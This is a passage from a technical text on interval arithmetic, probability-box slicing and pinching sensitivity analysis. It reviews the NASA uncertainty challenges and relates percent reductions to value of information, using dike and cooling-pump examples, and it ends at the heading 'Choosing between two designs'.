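Interval arithmetic replaces each operation in a formula with a rule for the end points:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
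- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.
- [a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided [c, d] does not contain zero.

In one of the 10,000 combinations for the dike, the wave height is between 0 and 1.02 metres and the steepness between 0.0235 and 0.0294. The strength, ΔD, is [1.60, 1.65] × [0.68, 0.72] = [1.088, 1.188]. The stress, calculated by the same rules, is between 0 and about 0.80, so the safety margin is between about 0.29 and 1.19 metres.

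The result is an outer bound, and it is exact if each variable appears only once in the formula. A repeated variable can inflate it, because each appearance is free to take a different value. For x in [0, 1]:

- x − x is 0 whatever the value of x.
- [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1] by the subtraction rule.

Rewriting the formula sometimes removes the false width. For x in [0.2, 0.9], interval arithmetic gives x(1 − x) a range of [0.02, 0.72]. Writing the same expression as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², in which x appears once, gives the exact range, [0.09, 0.25].

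If no such rewriting exists, the analyst can cut the interval into pieces, calculate a range for each piece and combine the ranges. Using ten equal pieces narrows the result for x − x from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1]. But cutting six inputs into ten pieces each produces a million combinations.

Repeating an input in a formula is sometimes harmless. The slope angle α appears twice in the dike formula, but a steeper slope raises the stress through both appearances, so both reach their worst case at the same angle.

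### Checking end points

If the output only rises or only falls as each input rises, two model runs give its exact range, one with every input at its most favourable end and one with every input at its least favourable. An analyst who doesn't know which way each input moves the output can run every combination of end points, which takes 64 runs for six inputs and over a million for twenty. This works even if the analyst can't see the model's formula.

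If the output peaks inside the range, as x(1 − x) does, the end points give only an inner bound. When the formula is available, interval arithmetic can rule this out by calculating the range of the output's derivative with respect to each input. If that range lies wholly on one side of zero, the output has no interior peak or trough in that input. None of the dike's six derivatives changes sign. A range that includes zero is inconclusive, because a repeated variable may have widened it.

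### Slicing probability boxes

Inputs that vary need more work. Schöbi and Sudret (2016), in *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, set out a general form of the procedure that Ferson and Tucker applied to the dike. The analyst cuts each input's p-box into horizontal slices. A slice between cumulative probabilities c₁ and c₂ becomes the interval

[F_upper⁻¹(c₁), F_lower⁻¹(c₂)],

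which runs from the value where the upper curve reaches c₁ to the value where the lower curve reaches c₂. The rest follows the earlier procedure for independent quantities, with a search of the model in place of a single arithmetic operation:

```
for each combination of slices, one from each input:
    lo = smallest model output over the slices' intervals
    hi = largest model output over the slices' intervals
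    store [lo, hi] with the product of the slices' probabilities
build the output p-box from the stored intervals
```

This gives an outer bound if each search finds the true extremes or values beyond them. Slicing also adds some false breadth, as it did in the studies of A + B. Cutting a precise distribution into n equal slices gives it a breadth of 1/n of its range. For example, a uniform distribution from 0 to 10 has a breadth of 0.5 with 20 slices and 0.1 with 100. Pinching an input to a precise distribution therefore looks slightly less effective than it is.

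Each varying input multiplies the number of combinations by its number of slices. The dike calculation has only 10,000 combinations because four of its six inputs are plain intervals. If all six varied, with 100 slices each, there would be a trillion combinations, and each would require two searches.

The analyst can reduce the computation by drawing random probability levels, as Bi and colleagues did, instead of working through every combination. The analyst can then choose how much computation to do, but the result is no longer guaranteed to contain the true range.

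Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many draws. Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models*, say that estimating a failure probability P to within about 10% usually requires 100/P draws. Engineering failure probabilities are typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, so this means 100,000 to 100 million draws, each with its own searches. Ferson and Tucker also see no apparent way for these sampling methods to represent unknown dependence. An analyst relying on such methods could not pinch the dependence between two inputs, and for the cooling pumps that dependence mattered more than either failure probability.

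### A loop within a loop

If the analyst knows each distribution's family but has only intervals for its parameters, two nested loops can bound the failure probability. The outer loop selects a value for every unknown quantity, written together as θ. The inner loop then draws the varying inputs from the resulting precise distributions and counts failures. The bounds are

P_lower = min over θ of P(failure | θ) and P_upper = max over θ of P(failure | θ).

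The costs multiply, so 200 settings with 100,000 draws each take 20 million model runs.

The outer loop can miss the worst setting, which makes the bound too narrow. This happened with Ferson and Tucker's 10,000 random settings for the dike. An optimiser that moved towards worse settings would probably have come much closer to the worst one, because the risk rises steadily towards one extreme combination.

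Noise in the inner loop widens the estimated range. Suppose the unknown parameters have no influence and the failure probability is always 0.01. With 1,000 draws at each of 100 settings, the lowest estimate will be around 0.003 and the highest around 0.018, so the analyst would report a range where none exists. Reusing the same random numbers at every setting prevents this by making all the estimates equal, although they could all be wrong by the same amount.

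### Replacing a slow model

When each model run takes minutes or hours, analysts fit a surrogate, a fast formula that approximates the model from a limited number of runs. Schöbi and Sudret (2016) fit polynomials at two levels. The first polynomial replaces the model, and a second pair replaces the searches for the smallest and largest output by predicting them directly from the inputs' probability levels. Errors can come from either fit or from the searches used to train the second pair, so the analyst has to check all three. The second level is unnecessary if the output only rises or only falls as each input increases.

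Their 2017 paper uses Gaussian processes, the type of surrogate that Rohmer used to find target reductions. A failure probability depends only on whether the safety margin is positive or negative, so the surrogate must predict the margin's sign correctly but can be inaccurate about its size.

Surrogates suit pinching because valid pinch values lie inside the original ranges. A surrogate that covers those ranges can be used for the baseline and every pinch, so the analyst needs only one set of slow model runs. But the surrogate must be accurate enough to rank the inputs correctly. An error equal to 2% of the baseline breadth could reverse the order of two inputs whose reductions differ by one percentage point.

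Ferson and Tucker know of no way to carry uncertainty rigorously through a model that can only be sampled. They recommend treating the surrogate's remaining error as another uncertain input. That error can go undetected when there are few runs. A linear surrogate for the jet engine's 63 inputs would need at least 64 runs, and with exactly 64 it would normally fit every run perfectly, even if it was inaccurate elsewhere.

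### How errors distort the percent reduction

The percent reduction compares two calculated widths, so an error in either one affects it. Suppose the true baseline width is 10 and the true pinched width is 6, a reduction of 40%. If both calculated widths are too large by 1, the reduction appears to be 1 − 7/11, or 36%. A repeated variable can instead make the reduction appear too large, as x did in x + z − x.

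An analyst who has both inner and outer bounds can put limits on the reduction. If the baseline width is between 9 and 11 and the pinched width is between 5 and 6, the reduction is at least 1 − 6/9 = 33% and at most 1 − 5/11 = 55%. Two inputs whose ranges of reduction overlap cannot be ranked from these ranges, even if the analyst has chosen a single pinch value for each.

Inner bounds from random sampling can be much too narrow when there are many inputs. The sum of ten quantities, each in [0, 1], has a true range 10 wide, and fixing one quantity reduces that width by 10%. A range taken from 100 random combinations is only about 4.5 wide on average, because the ten quantities are almost never all near the same end of their ranges. With one quantity fixed, the average width is about 4.3, so the reduction appears to be about 5%.

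Chance differences between the two samples are larger than this gap. If the analyst draws a new sample for the pinched calculation, its range will be wider than the baseline range more than a third of the time, making the percent reduction negative. The same problem caused the false positives in Ochnio and de Angelis's sampled indices. Using the same random numbers before and after the pinch removes part of the noise, and repeating the whole analysis with different random numbers shows how much remains.

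### Networks of interval probabilities

Many risk models are networks of conditional probabilities. In a Bayesian network, each node is an event or variable, and arrows lead to it from the nodes that directly influence it. A table gives the node's probabilities for each combination of those nodes' states. Fault trees are a special case. When the tables contain intervals instead of single numbers, the model is a credal network.

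Suppose a flood can disable both cooling pumps. The pumps fail independently once the analyst knows whether there has been a flood, and the network has five imprecise entries. If f is the probability of a flood, the probability of losing both pumps is

f × m₁ × b₁ + (1 − f) × m₀ × b₀,

where m and b are the failure probabilities of the main and backup pumps, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without a flood. With the intervals below, the risk lies in [0.0013, 0.0279]. The table shows the reduction in its width from fixing each entry at its midpoint.

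| Entry | Interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Main pump fails, no flood (m₀) | [0.01, 0.05] | 37% |
| Backup fails, no flood (b₀) | [0.1, 0.4] | 34% |
| Flood (f) | [0.001, 0.01] | 18% |
| Main pump fails, flood (m₁) | [0.5, 0.9] | 7% |
| Backup fails, flood (b₁) | [0.6, 0.9] | 5% |

Analysts also use such networks to infer causes from evidence. If both pumps have failed, the probability that a flood was the cause is the first term of the formula divided by the whole formula. Its true range is [0.015, 0.89]. Because f and the flood entries appear in both the numerator and the denominator, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 6.3, which is impossible for a probability.

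Checking end points gives the exact range for both questions, because each probability moves in only one direction as any single entry increases. This takes 32 calculations here, but the number doubles with every additional imprecise entry. In *Sensitivity analysis for bayesian networks with interval probabilities*, Tolo, Patelli and Beer (2017) describe this growth as one of the two main obstacles to using probability bounds in Bayesian networks. The other is that the output can be too imprecise to support a decision.

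Calculating exact bounds in credal networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. Approximate methods exist, but one that improves a single table at a time can stop before it reaches the true extreme and so return an inner bound. *CREPO* (Cabañas and Antonucci, 2021) provides a collection of artificial credal networks with exact answers, which developers can use to measure such errors.

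For the second obstacle, Tolo and colleagues look for the change to a single entry that would bring the output to a chosen level of imprecision. Suppose the risk range is now 0.0266 wide, and a decision about the pumps needs it to be no wider than 0.020. Fixing the flood probability at its midpoint leaves a width of 0.0217, which is still too wide. Narrowing the interval for m₀ by two thirds around its midpoint would reach the target.

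Real networks may also contain continuous quantities, such as water levels, which exact algorithms cannot handle directly. Tolo, Patelli and Beer's *An open toolbox for the reduction, inference computation and sensitivity analysis* first converts these into events with interval probabilities. A water level, for example, might become an interval for the probability that water overtops a wall. One way to calculate such a probability, the first-order reliability method, replaces the curved boundary between safe and failed states with a flat one. The toolbox generalises this method to imprecise inputs. If the real boundary curves strongly, the resulting intervals may be wrong, and exact calculation on the network would not correct them.

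### Current software

hyriskR, a package for the statistical language R, has functions made for pinching. The function propag calculates the baseline, pinching_fun repeats the calculation with one input fixed at a chosen number, and sensi_pinching returns the percent reduction. The user can measure the reduction by the area between the curves, the interval for a quantile, or the interval for the probability of crossing a threshold. Besides intervals and p-boxes, the package accepts possibility distributions, which grade the values in an interval by how plausible they are.

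The package draws random samples and searches for the extremes at each draw, so its bounds are not guaranteed. Its help page for propag, *Joint propagation of uncertainty*, recommends several hundred draws. That may be enough to estimate breadth, but not the probability of rare failures. If the upper failure probability is 0.001, 500 purely random draws have about a 61% chance of containing no failures, in which case the analyst would report an upper limit of zero.

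Even the dike demonstration, with 1,000 draws, is noisy. Its reported 56.76% reduction in the width of the failure probability corresponds to 74 failures before the pinch and 32 after. If the two sets of draws were independent and random, the standard error of that reduction would be about nine percentage points. The package's default sampling scheme spreads draws more evenly, which should reduce the error. The code also sets the mean wave steepness to 0.03, although the table of inputs lists 0.04. Lower steepness makes failure more likely.

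UncertaintyQuantification.jl, a package for the Julia programming language, offers both the nested loops and the random-level version of slicing. It can run external engineering programs and spread the work over a computing cluster. The nested loops also return the parameter values that produced each end of the range, so the analyst can see which combination causes the worst case. To pinch an input, the user redefines it and runs the analysis again.

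The package's developers tested it on a sum with a known answer. Random slicing gave an upper failure probability of 0.0000388, 23% above the exact value of 0.0000317. An error of that size in the baseline alone would make a pinch with no effect appear to lower the upper limit by 18%, while the same error in the pinched calculation alone would make it appear to raise the limit by 23%.

pyAgrum, a free Python package, has a tutorial called *Sensitivity analysis for Bayesian networks using credal networks* on replacing the exact probabilities in a Bayesian network with intervals and recalculating the results. Tolo and colleagues' methods are part of OpenCossan, a general-purpose MATLAB package.

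## Tests on NASA's uncertainty challenges

A percent reduction is a prediction of how much the output range would narrow if someone learned more about an input. Analysts can rarely check it, because the recommended research may take years or never happen. Two challenge problems from NASA's Langley Research Center, in 2014 and 2019, allowed a partial check. Each team received a computer model with imprecise inputs, ranked those inputs, and could ask NASA for narrower ranges for a few of them. The team could then compare the output bounds from before and after the ranges were narrowed.

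### An aircraft with 17 imprecise parameters

The 2014 problem used a model of a remotely operated twin-jet aircraft, which teams could run without seeing its formulas. The model had 21 uncertain parameters, p1 to p21:

- Four varied according to precise distributions.
- Four were constants somewhere in [0, 1].
- Thirteen varied according to distributions of a known family, with intervals for their parameters.

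Seventeen parameters were therefore imprecise. The 21 parameters determined five intermediate quantities, x1 to x5, which in turn determined eight scores, one for each requirement on the aircraft. A positive score meant that the aircraft failed that requirement. If w is the highest of the eight scores, the teams had to bound

J1 = E[w] and J2 = P(w ≥ 0).

J1 is the average worst score, and J2 is the probability of failure.

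NASA supplied 50 observations of x1, which depends on p1 to p5, but these narrowed the input ranges only slightly. In *Uncertainty management in multidisciplinary design of critical safety systems*, Patelli, Alvarez and colleagues could significantly narrow only the ranges for the means of p1 and p5. One of their methods narrowed the range for p1's mean from [0.6, 0.8] to [0.63, 0.76], while another couldn't narrow the range for p5's mean.

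Each team could then request refined versions of four of the 17 imprecise parameters. In *Uncertainty Reduction using Bayesian Inference and Sensitivity Analysis*, Sankararaman compares this limit to the time and budget constraints of real engineering.

### Refining one parameter at a time

Sankararaman ranked the parameters by Sobol' indices rather than by pinching. He had to treat the unknown quantities as random, and he updated their distributions using the 50 observations. The parameter p1 had the highest first-order index for both outputs, 0.42 for J1 and 0.35 for J2. The next highest were p21 for J1, at 0.10, and p12 for J2, at 0.29.

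These estimates contain some error. Learning p1 to p5 together should explain at least as much variance as learning p1 alone, but Sankararaman's index for the group is only 0.33 for J2. An error of 0.02 is too small to change the top ranks, but many other parameters score below 0.01, so their order means little.

He argued against requesting the four leading parameters at once, though he could have, because each refinement can change the ranking of the rest. A narrower range for p1, for example, changes what the observations of x1 imply about p2, p4 and p5. He therefore requested p1, repeated the whole analysis, and used the new ranking to choose p5 and p12. After another round he chose p2.

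| Parameters refined | Range of J1 | Range of J2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0.02, 1.11] | [0.09, 0.70] |
| p1 | [0.05, 0.22] | [0.20, 0.60] |
| p1, p5, p12 | [0.04, 0.15] | [0.28, 0.41] |
| p1, p5, p12, p2 | [0.04, 0.15] | [0.30, 0.41] |

Refining p1, the top-ranked parameter, narrowed the range of J1 by 84% and that of J2 by 34%. The indices were a poor guide to the size of this effect. Values of 0.42 for J1 and 0.35 for J2 would correspond to reductions of about 24% and 19% if the distributions kept their shapes. The actual reductions were larger partly because the new range for p1 allowed the observations to narrow other parameters too. The ends of the J1 and J2 ranges also depend on a few extreme samples.

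In the last step, Sankararaman chose p2 to reduce the uncertainty in J1, knowing that it might not affect J2, and passed over p14, which he expected to help with J2. To two decimal places, the range of J1 stayed the same and the range of J2 narrowed slightly. He considers the overall pattern of refinement consistent with his choices, and J1 may have become more concentrated within its range, but the published ranges don't support his prediction about p2.

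The table also shows the lower end of J1 falling from 0.05 to 0.04 as the inputs became more precise. Sankararaman's ranges are the smallest and largest values in a sample, so they are inner bounds and vary by chance.

His analysis of failures supports the choice of p1 and p12. Of 5,000 simulated cases, 1,067 failed, and all of them violated the fourth requirement. Near the boundary between success and failure, that requirement's score depended mainly on x3, which p12 influences, and x1, which p1 influences. It did not depend on x5, which is p21 itself.

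### Pinching and Sobol' indices on the same aircraft

Patelli and colleagues ranked the parameters both ways. For pinching, they used a method based on nonspecificity that Alvarez, a member of the team, had developed earlier. They fixed each imprecise quantity in turn at five points, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way along its interval. Each time, they divided the nonspecificity of the output intervals by the nonspecificity before pinching. They scored each quantity by averaging the squares of its five fractions, so a lower score meant it was more important.

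For the intermediate quantities, pinching and Sobol' indices gave almost the same rankings. Both ranked the parameters p1, p5, p4, p2 for x1 and p6, p7, p8, p10 for x2. Both also put p12 first for x3 and p16 first for x4. They disagreed about second and third place for x4, where the pinching scores were 0.779 and 0.786. Sankararaman's indices agreed with both methods on the top parameter for each of the four quantities. This is better evidence that the methods agree than the jet-engine study provided.

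Parameters that ranked high for an intermediate quantity did not always rank high for the aircraft. For example, p16 dominated x4, but Sankararaman's index for p16's effect on J2 was only 0.002.

For J1 and J2, Patelli and colleagues measured the width of the output intervals instead of their nonspecificity, and used only ten intervals in each calculation. On J2, p12 scored 0.189 and the mean of p1 scored 0.571. Judging by the square roots of these scores, fixing p12 typically left about 43% of the width, and fixing the mean of p1 left about 76%. Refining p1 could probably narrow the intervals more than its score indicates, because the pinch left its variance imprecise. Sobol' indices also ranked p12 first for J2 and p1 second.

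The pinching scores for J1 are less reliable. The three top-ranked inputs, p21, p6 and p1, scored 0.726, 0.751 and 0.763. The next input, p7, scored 1.007, which would mean that fixing it within its interval made the output more uncertain. Exact calculation rules this out, so p7's score must be off by at least 0.007, and the gaps between the top three scores are not much larger. Sobol' indices also ranked p21 first, but put p5 and p4 next instead of p6 and p1.

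The team requested p1, p12, p21 and p4. They could not separate the effects of p4 and p5, and chose p4 because the observations had already narrowed p5.

### How far the failure probability narrowed

Patelli and colleagues bounded the outputs in two ways. They searched for the best and worst settings of the imprecise quantities, and they also propagated intervals from sampled probability levels. The second method ignores the known distribution families, so it tends to give wider bounds.

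| Calculation | Parameters refined | J2 before | J2 after | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankararaman, sampling | p1, p2, p5, p12 | [0.09, 0.70] | [0.30, 0.41] | 82% |
| Patelli and colleagues, search | p1, p4, p12, p21 | [0.064, 0.82] | [0.24, 0.38] | 81% |
| Patelli and colleagues, intervals | p1, p4, p12, p21 | [0, 1] | [0.20, 0.41] | 79% |

Both teams had predicted that p1 and p12 would matter most for J2, and both refined them. Their other two choices differed, but the range of J2 narrowed by about the same percentage for each team. This suggests that refining p1 and p12 caused most of the narrowing. Sankararaman's intermediate results support this, because J2's range narrowed most when he refined p12 together with p5, which he expected to affect mainly J1.

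There are 2,380 ways to choose four of the 17 parameters, and neither paper reports the result of refining four low-ranked ones instead. If that had also narrowed J2 by 80%, the rankings would have been of little use. NASA could have supplied those refinements for comparison, since it had designed the problem and knew the answers. The teams also received their refinements for free and could count on a narrower range, whereas real research costs money and may find nothing useful.

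J1 is harder to compare across teams. After refinement, Sankararaman's upper limit was 0.15, while Patelli and colleagues got 1.11 by search and 3.05 by intervals. Patelli and colleagues found that most values of w are near zero but rare ones exceed 1,000. A value of 1,000 that occurs once in a thousand cases adds 1 to the average, so the upper limit depends heavily on whether the sample contains such a case. Sankararaman used 500 samples for each setting of the imprecise quantities, and Patelli and colleagues' search used 1,000.

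The rankings also applied only to the original aircraft design. Patelli and colleagues later adjusted the design to minimize the upper limit of J2. For the new design, p14 had the largest effect on J2, followed by p2, although neither had seemed important before. The redesign lowered the upper limit of J2 from 0.38 to about 0.30 and the lower limit from 0.24 to about 0.005. The safer design therefore had a range about twice as wide, and an engineer comparing the designs only by the width of that range would have chosen the original.

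### The 2019 challenge

In the 2019 problem, the teams had to infer more of the uncertainty. The system had a feedback controller with nine adjustable settings, and had to be stable, settle quickly and use an acceptable amount of energy. Five inputs varied within [0, 2], but NASA did not give their distributions. Four constants, e1 to e4, had unknown values in the same range. The teams received 100 recordings of how one part of the system behaved over five seconds, and later 100 recordings of the whole system. They could request up to four refinements of the constants.

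The baseline bound therefore depended on how each team interpreted the recordings. Gray, Wimbush and colleagues (2021), in *From inference to design*, described the five varying inputs with beta distributions and allowed them to be correlated. This added 20 unknown parameters to the original four. They estimated all 24 together and drew an envelope around the resulting distributions. Because they could only sample the model, this envelope was an inner approximation of the p-box.

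Gray and colleagues used pinching alongside variance-based indices to decide which parameters to prioritise. They call pinching a "value-of-information" approach, where "value" means the reduction in the output's uncertainty rather than the gain from a better decision.

In *Robust optimisation of a dynamic Black-box system under severe uncertainty*, Lye, Kitahara and colleagues (2022) described the uncertainty in two ways, first with beta distributions and then with staircase distributions, which are histograms of 50 bars that can take almost any shape. Both versions initially treated the five varying inputs as independent. The staircase version gave narrower ranges that still generally enclosed the recordings, so the team used it for the later tasks.

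### Adaptive pinching

Lye and colleagues developed a form of pinching that searches for the most informative part of each parameter's range:

1. Calculate the baseline uncertainty. For the system's response over time, this is the breadth of the output p-box at six moments, with each breadth multiplied by the time since the previous moment and the results added.
2. Divide the range of one parameter into ten equal bins.
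3. Keep only the existing samples whose value for that parameter falls in the first bin, and recalculate the uncertainty.
4. Repeat this for the other nine bins.
5. Take the bin that leaves the least uncertainty, and score the parameter as S = 1 − Ω_p/Ω₀, where Ω_p is the uncertainty left and Ω₀ is the baseline.
6. Do the same for each of the other parameters, and rank them from the highest score to the lowest.

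The analysis takes less than a minute because it reuses samples the team already has, whereas estimating the parameters from the recordings took five to eight hours. The procedure also prevents the analyst from choosing a convenient pinch value. But the score is a best case, because adaptive pinching ranks parameters only by the largest reduction, and a parameter's true value may be in a bin that gives a much smaller reduction. Ferson and Tucker's searches give both the smallest and the largest reduction.

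Reusing samples also tends to exaggerate how much restricting a parameter narrows the output range. Each bin keeps only about 50 of the 500 sampled settings, and the extremes of 50 samples are usually closer together than those of 500. If the output is normally distributed across the settings and a parameter has no effect on it, restricting that parameter to one bin would still appear to narrow the range by about 26% on average. The bin with the largest reduction out of ten would show about 40%.

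The table shows how much the best pinch narrowed the range of the failure probability in Lye and colleagues' results. They ran the first two analyses after two refinements and the last after all four.

| Parameter | Original design | First redesign | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 53% | 49% | 37% |
| e2 | 57% | 55% | 38% |
| e3 | 44% | 43% | 72% |
| e4 | 39% | 39% | 39% |

The lowest scores are all close to 40%, about what a parameter with no effect might get. The real influence of e4 may therefore be much smaller than 39%, and the order of the last three parameters for the final design is probably meaningless. The highest scores stand out more clearly, particularly the 72% for e3. A fairer comparison would draw 500 new settings inside each bin.

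### Asking for the low-ranked parameters first

For the system's response over time, adaptive pinching initially ranked e2 first and e4 last with both the beta and staircase distributions. Lye and colleagues nevertheless asked NASA to refine the lower end of e4 first, then the lower end of e3. They reasoned that they could learn little from the recordings about a parameter that barely affected the response, so only NASA could improve their knowledge of it.

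Pinching is meant to measure how much the output would narrow if an input were better known, and this reasoning doesn't address that. The recordings may be uninformative about e4, but if e4 has little effect on the output, a better range for it will do little to narrow the output. An analyst choosing what to study needs a parameter that affects the output and that existing data can't determine.

The third request was again for the lower end of e4. Only the fourth, for the upper end of e2, followed the ranking. By then the team had noticed that some simulated responses became unstable. Adding correlations between three of the varying inputs cut the unstable samples from 165 to 39, and none remained after the team refined e2 and e4 and re-estimated the model. This fits the high rank of e2, although the team made the changes together.

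The range of the failure probability narrowed by 87% for the original design, from [0.027, 0.275] to [0.039, 0.070], and by 91% for the first redesign, from [0.015, 0.138] to [0.004, 0.015]. The refinements account for only part of this. Between the two calculations, Lye and colleagues also used the 100 recordings of the whole system and replaced the p-boxes for the five varying inputs with single distributions based on the most probable parameter values. This replacement removed the remaining uncertainty about those distributions by assumption.

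### When the refined range excludes the old one

Pinching assumes that the true value of an input lies inside its current bounds. Just before the last two refinements, Lye and colleagues' range for e2 was [0.779, 0.934], which did not overlap NASA's refined range. When they estimated the model again, e2 fell in [0.535, 0.570], and the estimate for e1 also moved to a range that did not overlap its old one.

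The pinch that ranked e2 first for the original design placed e2 between 0.846 and 0.867. This is outside NASA's range, so the case was impossible if that range contained the true value. The first redesign shows the effect on the output: pinching e2 had predicted a failure probability in [0.018, 0.080]. The range narrowed, as predicted, but the final estimate, [0.004, 0.015], lies entirely below the predicted range.

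The error came from the bounds the team used in the pinching analysis. They had turned their estimates into intervals by keeping the values whose estimated probability density was above a small fraction of its peak, such as 2.5%. Such an interval can exclude the true value if the model or the estimation method is wrong. After the first two refinements, the staircase version had confined e2 to [0.761, 0.974]. The beta version, which the team had set aside as too conservative, still allowed values from about 0.35 to 1.25, which includes the range they eventually found.

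## When a narrower bound is worth paying for

Ferson and Tucker call the percent reduction an estimate of the value of further empirical information about an input, and by value they mean how much less uncertain the result would be. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. A study can greatly narrow a risk bound and still have no value in this sense if the decision-maker would have done the same thing without it.

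### What learning an input is worth

The decision-theoretic measure for a single input is the expected value of partial perfect information, or EVPPI. "Partial" means that the decision-maker learns one input exactly while the others stay uncertain. If a is an action, U(a) its payoff and X the input, then

EVPPI(X) = E_X[max_a E(U(a) | X)] − max_a E(U(a)).

The first term is the expected payoff if the decision-maker learns X and then takes the best action for that value, averaged over the possible values of X. The second is the expected payoff of the best action given present knowledge. The difference is the most the decision-maker should pay to learn X.

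The University of Sheffield explains the expected value of perfect information about all inputs in *SAVI*, its tool for health economists, by imagining that every parameter's confidence interval shrinks to zero. Pinching starts from the same thought experiment but measures the remaining width of the risk bound instead of the improvement in the decision.

Suppose losing both cooling pumps costs $100 million, and the owner can rent a third pump, which removes the risk, for $1 million a year. Renting pays if the annual risk exceeds 0.01. Calculating the EVPPI also requires a probability distribution for each input, so suppose the two failure probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed over their intervals, [0.01, 0.05] and [0.1, 0.4]. The average risk is then 0.0075 and the expected loss is $750,000 a year, so the owner doesn't rent.

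Learning the main pump's failure probability would change that decision if the probability is above 0.04. There is a 25% chance of this, and renting would then save an average of $125,000 a year, so the EVPPI is $31,250 a year. The owner would also rent after learning that the backup's failure probability is above one third. There is a 22% chance of this, and renting would then save an average of $100,000 a year, so the EVPPI is about $22,200 a year.

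The pumps rank in the same order by EVPPI as by pinching, which gave reductions of 53% for the main pump and 47% for the backup. Unlike these percentages, the EVPPI depends on the price of the third pump.

| Annual cost of the third pump | EVPPI, main pump | EVPPI, backup | Value of learning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $31,250 | $22,200 | $80,500 |
| $1.5 million | $0 | $0 | $9,300 |
| $2.5 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

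If renting costs $2.5 million, no finding about the pumps could justify it, because the largest possible expected loss is $2 million. If it costs $1.5 million, a bad finding about one pump isn't enough. Even if the main pump's failure probability were 0.05, the expected loss with an average backup would be only $1.25 million. Bad findings about both pumps could justify renting, so the two studies have value only if both are done.

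### Probabilities that the intervals don't supply

The uniform distributions were an assumption. If we instead assume, with the same evidence from the engineers, that the logarithms of the two failure probabilities are uniformly distributed, the EVPPI at a rental of $1 million falls from $31,250 to about $2,000 for the main pump, and from $22,200 to zero for the backup.

Hall's lower and upper indices include a version of the EVPPI, calculated over all the distributions the evidence allows. *Plain-language glossary for practitioners*, a supplement to a manuscript on value of information with imprecise probabilities, calls the resulting range the EVPPI interval. *Full unified implementation algorithm and supplementary implementation material*, from the same manuscript, describes an outer search over the allowed distributions that runs the decision model inside it.

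When the evidence consists only of intervals, the EVPPI interval can be too wide to help. If the pumps' failure probabilities are independent but can have any distributions within their limits, the EVPPI is between zero and $375,000 a year for the main pump, and between zero and $333,000 for the backup. It can be zero because a distribution may put all the probability on one value, which leaves nothing to learn. The main pump's EVPPI reaches $375,000 if the backup's failure probability is 0.4 and the main pump's has a 37.5% chance of being 0.05 and is otherwise 0.01. Learning that it is 0.05 would then save $1 million.

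The glossary classifies studies by their expected net benefit, the expected gain from a study minus its cost. A study is robustly worthwhile if even its lowest expected net benefit is above zero, and assumption-dependent if the range includes zero. With plain intervals, the lowest expected gain is always zero, so no study that costs money can be robustly worthwhile. That standard seems too strict for deciding what to study, since it would rule out research where the least is known.

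A decision-maker might instead judge each action by its lowest expected payoff. *Mathematical details for the imprecise-probability VOI definitions*, another supplement to the manuscript, proves that perfect information about all the inputs never has a negative value by this standard. In the pump example, the value is zero. A cautious owner rents the third pump now, which limits the cost to $1 million. If the owner does the research first, the worst case is learning that the third pump is necessary and renting it for the same $1 million. The research might well save the owner the rental, but a worst-case standard doesn't count that possible saving.

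The same supplement includes a formula that gives breadth a meaning in decisions. If the payoff lies in [ℓ, u], its lowest and highest expected values over the p-box are

E_low = ℓ + ∫ (1 − F_upper(x)) dx and E_high = ℓ + ∫ (1 − F_lower(x)) dx,

where both integrals run from ℓ to u. Subtracting one from the other leaves ∫ (F_upper(x) − F_lower(x)) dx, which is the breadth. So if the output is a payoff, a pinch that halves its breadth also halves the range of its expected value. Whether that affects the choice depends on where the range lies in relation to the payoffs of the other actions.

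### Pinching towards a tolerance limit

Many safety decisions compare the risk with a tolerance limit instead of weighing payoffs. Whatever the true inputs are, the activity is acceptable if the whole baseline bound lies below the limit and unacceptable if the whole bound lies above it. Research to narrow the bound can therefore change the decision only if the bound straddles the limit.

The finding that reduces the width by the largest percentage may still not settle whether the risk is tolerable. The pumps' risk lies in [0.001, 0.02]. Suppose the tolerance limit is 0.018. Showing that the main pump's failure probability is no higher than 0.045 would reduce the width by only 11%, but it would lower the upper end to 0.018, which is within the limit. Showing that the probability is exactly 0.046 would reduce the width by 27% but leave the upper end at 0.0184, just above the limit.

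A decision-based version of pinching looks for the input values that would settle the question:

1. Calculate the baseline bound, and stop if it lies entirely on one side of the limit.
2. Fix one input at each of its possible values in turn, with the others at full imprecision, and recalculate the bound.
3. Record which values put the whole bound at or below the limit, which put it above, and which leave it straddling.
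4. Repeat this for the other inputs.
5. If no value of any single input settles the question, try fixing pairs.

Fixing the main pump's probability at m gives a risk in [0.1m, 0.4m], and fixing the backup pump's probability at b gives a risk in [0.01b, 0.05b]. The table shows which values of m and b would settle the question.

| Tolerance limit | Main pump: acceptable | Main pump: unacceptable | Backup: acceptable | Backup: unacceptable |
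|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.0375 or less | None | 0.3 or less | None |
| 0.01 | 0.025 or less | None | 0.2 or less | None |
| 0.0045 | 0.01125 or less | Above 0.045 | None | None |
| 0.003 | None | Above 0.03 | None | Above 0.3 |

At a limit of 0.0045, no finding about the backup pump alone could establish whether the risk is acceptable, although fixing its input at the midpoint narrows the bound by 47%. At a limit of 0.01, a study of either pump could show that the risk is acceptable but not that it is unacceptable. Pinching either input to its midpoint would miss this possibility, because the resulting bound would still include the limit.

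For the dike, setting a tolerance limit of 0.01 on the failure probability gives an engineer a clearer and more useful answer than a percent reduction that could be almost anything. Any value of the model factor M above about 3.25 would settle whether the dike meets the limit, and such values make up almost nine tenths of M's interval. However, that share is not the probability that learning M would settle the question.

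*Value of Information Based on Decision Robustness* develops a related criterion for classifiers, which sort cases into categories. This criterion favours features that lead to decisions unlikely to change with more information.

### Choosing between two designs

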